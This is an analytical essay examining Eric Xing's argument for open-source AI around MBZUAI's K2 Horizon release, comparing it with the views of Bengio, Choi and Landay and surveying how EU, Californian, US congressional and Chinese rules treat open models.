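Xing does not appear to have named any such result. He gave none at Davos, even when Bengio offered the example of a virus that could kill half the planet. In MBZUAI's announcement of K2 Horizon, he said that a technology as important as AI should be "built with the world, not kept from it", and he mentioned no exception there or to Reuters. His argument leaves room for an exception, though, because at Davos he said he was assuming that AI is not something "you really want to get rid of", and a model whose main new ability was designing deadly viruses might not meet that condition.

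Other open developers have begun to set limits on their releases. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers release models in tiers, based on how safe they have shown each model to be and how much harm it could do. K2 Horizon might well pass under such a rule, since it trails the strongest models, but IFM would first have to run the tests for chemical and biological weapons it skipped.

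## Closed laboratories, concentrated power and the wider debate

Any rule that keeps dangerous models private gives somebody the power to decide which models are dangerous and who may use them. Today the companies that build closed models make most of these decisions. Xing challenged this kind of power when he complained about regulation in 2023 and when he asked about a single carmaker at Davos. In July 2025 he told Goldman that "open source applies pressure on closed systems" and that without it, fewer people could build with AI or even understand it.

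### From competition to safety

Xing did not explain why more carmakers would improve safety. The best explanation is probably that their cars fail in different ways. If one company's brakes are defective, most cars on the road can still stop. But if hospitals and banks all used the same AI model, a fault in it would affect them all at once. Competitors also have a reason to publicize each other's faults, and customers can leave a company they distrust.

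But competition did not make cars safe by itself. American manufacturers had competed for more than half a century before the federal government required seat belts in new cars in 1968. People who buy an unsafe car also bear much of the risk themselves, which gives them a reason to choose a better one. The victims of a cyberattack have no say in which model the attackers use, and the attackers will look for the one with the weakest safeguards. Suppose that each developer has a 10% chance of carelessly releasing a dangerous model, independently of the others. For *n* developers:

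chance of at least one careless release = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

That is 10% with one developer and about 65% with ten. More developers make a shared fault less damaging but also make attackers more likely to find what they want.

The comparison also supports competition more than openness. Carmakers keep many of their designs private, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already compete with closed models. Xing's argument also needs the claim that publishing how to build a model helps more developers enter the market, which he has not spelled out. K2 Horizon gives this claim some support. Xing's team published the data-building programs that produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and these programs could save a newcomer a lot of trial and error.

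The pressure on closed systems could lead companies to disclose more, but it could also lead them to reduce safety testing. A company that is ten months ahead of the open models can spend six months on safety tests and still release first. If its lead shrinks to four months, an open rival would overtake it during the same tests, so it might shorten them. Xing has not explained why the pressure would lead to more disclosure instead of faster releases.

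### What openness spreads

Anyone can copy K2 Horizon's files, but running the largest model still takes an eight-chip server, and IFM's instructions specify Nvidia's H200, a data-center chip. Each parameter takes two bytes in the format IFM recommends, so the weights alone take up

375 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 750 gigabytes

One H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so eight can hold the weights with room for the model's working memory. A good gaming computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory could hold about 3% of the weights. The smallest K2 Horizon model needs less than two gigabytes and would fit on many phones, but it is much less capable.

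Still, a hospital or a ministry can rent a suitable server and run a model that nobody can take away, which is a real advantage over a closed service. *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes how the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. A downloaded copy of K2 Horizon would have kept working under such an order.

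Openness does much less to spread the ability to build the next leading model, which still takes thousands of chips, a lot of money and scarce staff. IFM depends on these resources too. In MBZUAI's *Q&A with Eric Xing* (2024), Xing said that the university buys its chips in full compliance with American export controls, so a change in those controls could limit what IFM trains next. Large closed companies can read everything IFM publishes and use whatever is better than their own methods, without publishing anything in return. Openness therefore reduces their power over users but may leave their research lead intact.

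### Xing's own interests

Xing's university, MBZUAI, benefits if people accept his argument. The United Arab Emirates founded it by government decree in 2019 and funds it. Goldman wrote that the country wants "a seat at the table" and is not trying to win the AI race. Xing described the university to her as an "ambassador center" for American research norms, including open source and intellectual freedom. Open models suit this purpose because they earn goodwill and the university has no dominant closed product to protect. But the country also does business with developers of closed models, and Goldman reported that it was positioning itself as a partner for OpenAI.

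Xing, MBZUAI's president, says the university is independent. When it interviewed him, mostly about its alleged ties to China, he said it had operated with "full autonomy and freedom" since his appointment in 2020. He also said he had not dealt with the Chinese government or Chinese state enterprises on the university's policy, partnerships or sponsorship. In the same answer he acknowledged "full sponsorship from the UAE government". The university did not ask him whether he could publish something that would embarrass that government.

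Xing's interests do not refute his argument. Anyone with enough computing power can check whether K2 Horizon's training data explain its behavior, and the answer does not depend on who paid for the data. His interests matter more where readers have to rely on his judgment, as with his view that truly dangerous AI is very far off. The same reasoning applies to his opponents, since a company may profit from a safety rule that is still a good one.

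### What others would share

Of the other Davos panelists, Yejin Choi's view is closest to Xing's. In dig.watch's transcript, she said AI should be "of human, for human, by humans", and that different countries, public institutions, nonprofits and universities should all be able to create it. She was born in Korea and did not want countries like it to depend on one or two others for all their AI. Her best reason for openness is that building a good model takes so many resources that those with few need to share what they learn, and that sharing also improves the small models they can build.

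When the moderator asked whether a closed Korean model would satisfy her, Choi answered that people can choose to be open or closed, and that she supports open source "for the time being". She cares mainly about who can build AI, and openness is a way to let more countries do so. Xing sees openness as close to a duty of scientists, so he has less reason to give it up once more countries can build their own models.

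James Landay, a director of the Stanford institute, shares Xing's view that open weights are not enough. "That's not an open model. That's open distribution," he told Stanford HAI. His best reason is that without the training data, outsiders can watch what a model does but can only guess why. He wants developers to release code, tools and training data, or at least a thorough account of the data that others can audit. K2 Horizon might meet that standard even though IFM has withheld much of the data from the model's later training stages. Like Xing, Landay thinks universities should build leading models.

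Landay makes the argument about power more carefully than Xing does. He argues that a few companies decide who gets access, at what price, and whose values a model reflects, and that customers find it harder to leave a service as it accumulates their history. He does not claim that closed models are necessarily less safe today. He thinks full openness would make it matter less "whose flag is on the release". Xing seems to care more about which country a model comes from. He told Goldman that the United States needs institutions like MBZUAI if it wants influence in AI, because otherwise other countries will "define the direction".

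Bengio told Xing that he was just as worried about concentrated power, but he would have many parties share control of the most dangerous systems rather than give each party a copy. He wants a few such systems, "not just one", with no single company or government in charge of them. International treaties would back the arrangement, and he cited nuclear weapons and the European Union as precedents. His best reason is that many parties can share decisions about a system without each of them having the means to misuse it.

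However, nobody has built such an arrangement. Nuclear treaties have limited how many countries have the bomb, but each nuclear power still controls its own arsenal, so the treaties are a better precedent for restricting a technology than for sharing control of it. The European Union is a better example of shared power, though its members already had a great deal in common. A small country like the United Arab Emirates would also have to negotiate for a say in Bengio's arrangement, whereas it can use an open model without permission. Xing and Bengio agree that no single company should dominate, but Xing has not said whether he would accept shared control of a model too dangerous to publish.

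Closed laboratories increasingly give some customers earlier access to a model, or access to more of its abilities. Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI also gave its new model to select customers first, citing safety.

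The best reason for staged access is that it gives defenders a head start and lets the company withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Staged access fits Xing's advice that regulators should focus on products, distribution and use. But he objects to the secrecy that comes with it, since customers who get Mythos still can't see how Anthropic made the model. Anthropic also decides which organizations qualify, which is the kind of power that worries Choi and Landay.

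### The charge that regulation protects Big Tech

Xing made his harshest accusation in *The RenAIssance*. He wrote that the regulation people were pushing after the Bletchley summit was "designed to undermine" open-source developers, who threatened Big Tech's profits, or to raise the cost of developing AI for the benefit of a few. He denied that it was meant to prevent extinction. He was both predicting the regulation's effects and making an accusation about its purpose.

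The prediction is plausible. If complying with a safety law costs every developer $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of it on compliance, while one with $5 million spends 40%. Unless the law exempts small developers, it will favor big ones, even if lawmakers didn't intend it to.

Xing offered little evidence about the closed laboratories' motives. In 2023 OpenAI "openly advocated" licensing for powerful models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Licensing could have kept out competitors, but people who sincerely feared the technology would also have asked for it.

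The large companies have not all acted together since then. Stanford HAI reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies had warned Washington against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Nvidia also started an alliance for open models. The chief executive of G42, a state-backed Emirati company, called advanced open models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who runs a model, so it can profit from openness, as OpenAI can from secrecy.

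Closed companies also sometimes have an interest in weak rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft would regulate too little and put the company's business interests first.

Many safety advocates distrust the closed companies as much as Xing does. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told the Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the companies' unreleased models can do. The groups asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, which would let the government inspect a company without making it publish anything. These groups do not want regulation for the sake of Big Tech's profits.

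### How governments treat open models

The European Union's AI Act treats most open developers more leniently than closed ones. According to Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs*, the Act exempts them from keeping technical documentation for regulators, supplying it to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and architecture under a license that lets people freely use and modify the model. Because the developer does not have to publish all its training data, the exemption does not favor fully open models over open-weight ones.

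The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The largest K2 Horizon model uses only 23 billion of its parameters for each token. If it trained on 22 trillion tokens, as four of the six models did, its main training took about

6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (22 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

The later stages would have to more than double that again to reach the limit. K2 Horizon is therefore probably exempt, provided its license qualifies and the European Commission does not designate it separately. A successor that used ten times as much computing power would not be exempt. Xing's 2023 charge fits this law poorly, because the law reduces the burden on open developers and withdraws that benefit only from very large models.

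California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety policy whether or not their models are open, according to *SB 53 FAQs*. The version described there also barred the state's attorney general from extending the rules to "less well-resourced developers" without new legislation, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to crush small competitors.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

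| Bill | Who tests models | Main requirement | Difficulty for open developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | The government can block a model effectively only before people download it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before an advanced model's release | The government cannot take back an approval once copies are public |
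| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | The developer might have to pay for harm by copies it cannot monitor |

Whether these bills would restrict K2 Horizon depends on which developers they cover. One supporter of the July version of the FRONTIER Act said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that it covered only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, not startups. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which the regulator could raise. A state-funded institute with little revenue might fall below them, and K2 Horizon is well behind the strongest models. If MONITOR covered K2 Horizon, it would be the most direct obstacle, because IFM would need permission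 to publish. Because IFM is in Abu Dhabi, Congress would also have to decide how to treat foreign models that Americans can download.

Another bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), would direct the Federal Trade Commission to require developers to publish information about their models' training data and algorithms. IFM already publishes much of this information, so the burden would fall mainly on closed companies.

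China promotes open models abroad while considering limits at home. Stan reported that at the September 2026 summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes the United Arab Emirates, President Xi Jinping proposed a Chinese-led community for open-source AI. The summit's joint declaration did not mention the idea. Meanwhile, Beijing was weighing curbs on China's own models. Such curbs would not stop IFM from publishing, but they could raise the marginal risk of its future releases by leaving attackers fewer comparable models to download. The curbs also do not fit Xing's charge, because they would restrain some of China's largest technology companies.

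Xi's offer also shows how openness can create dependence. Xing has pointed out that countries that adopt open-weight models must wait for the developer's next version. A fully open release gives its sponsor less leverage, because others can learn to build the next version themselves.

Open developers may have more to fear from rules that assume a company still controls its model after release. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a July proposal that would require top AI companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. If this requirement applied to downloaded copies, no open developer could comply. Xing could not easily dismiss the proposal as a favor to Big Tech, because he also wants AI systems to have an off switch.
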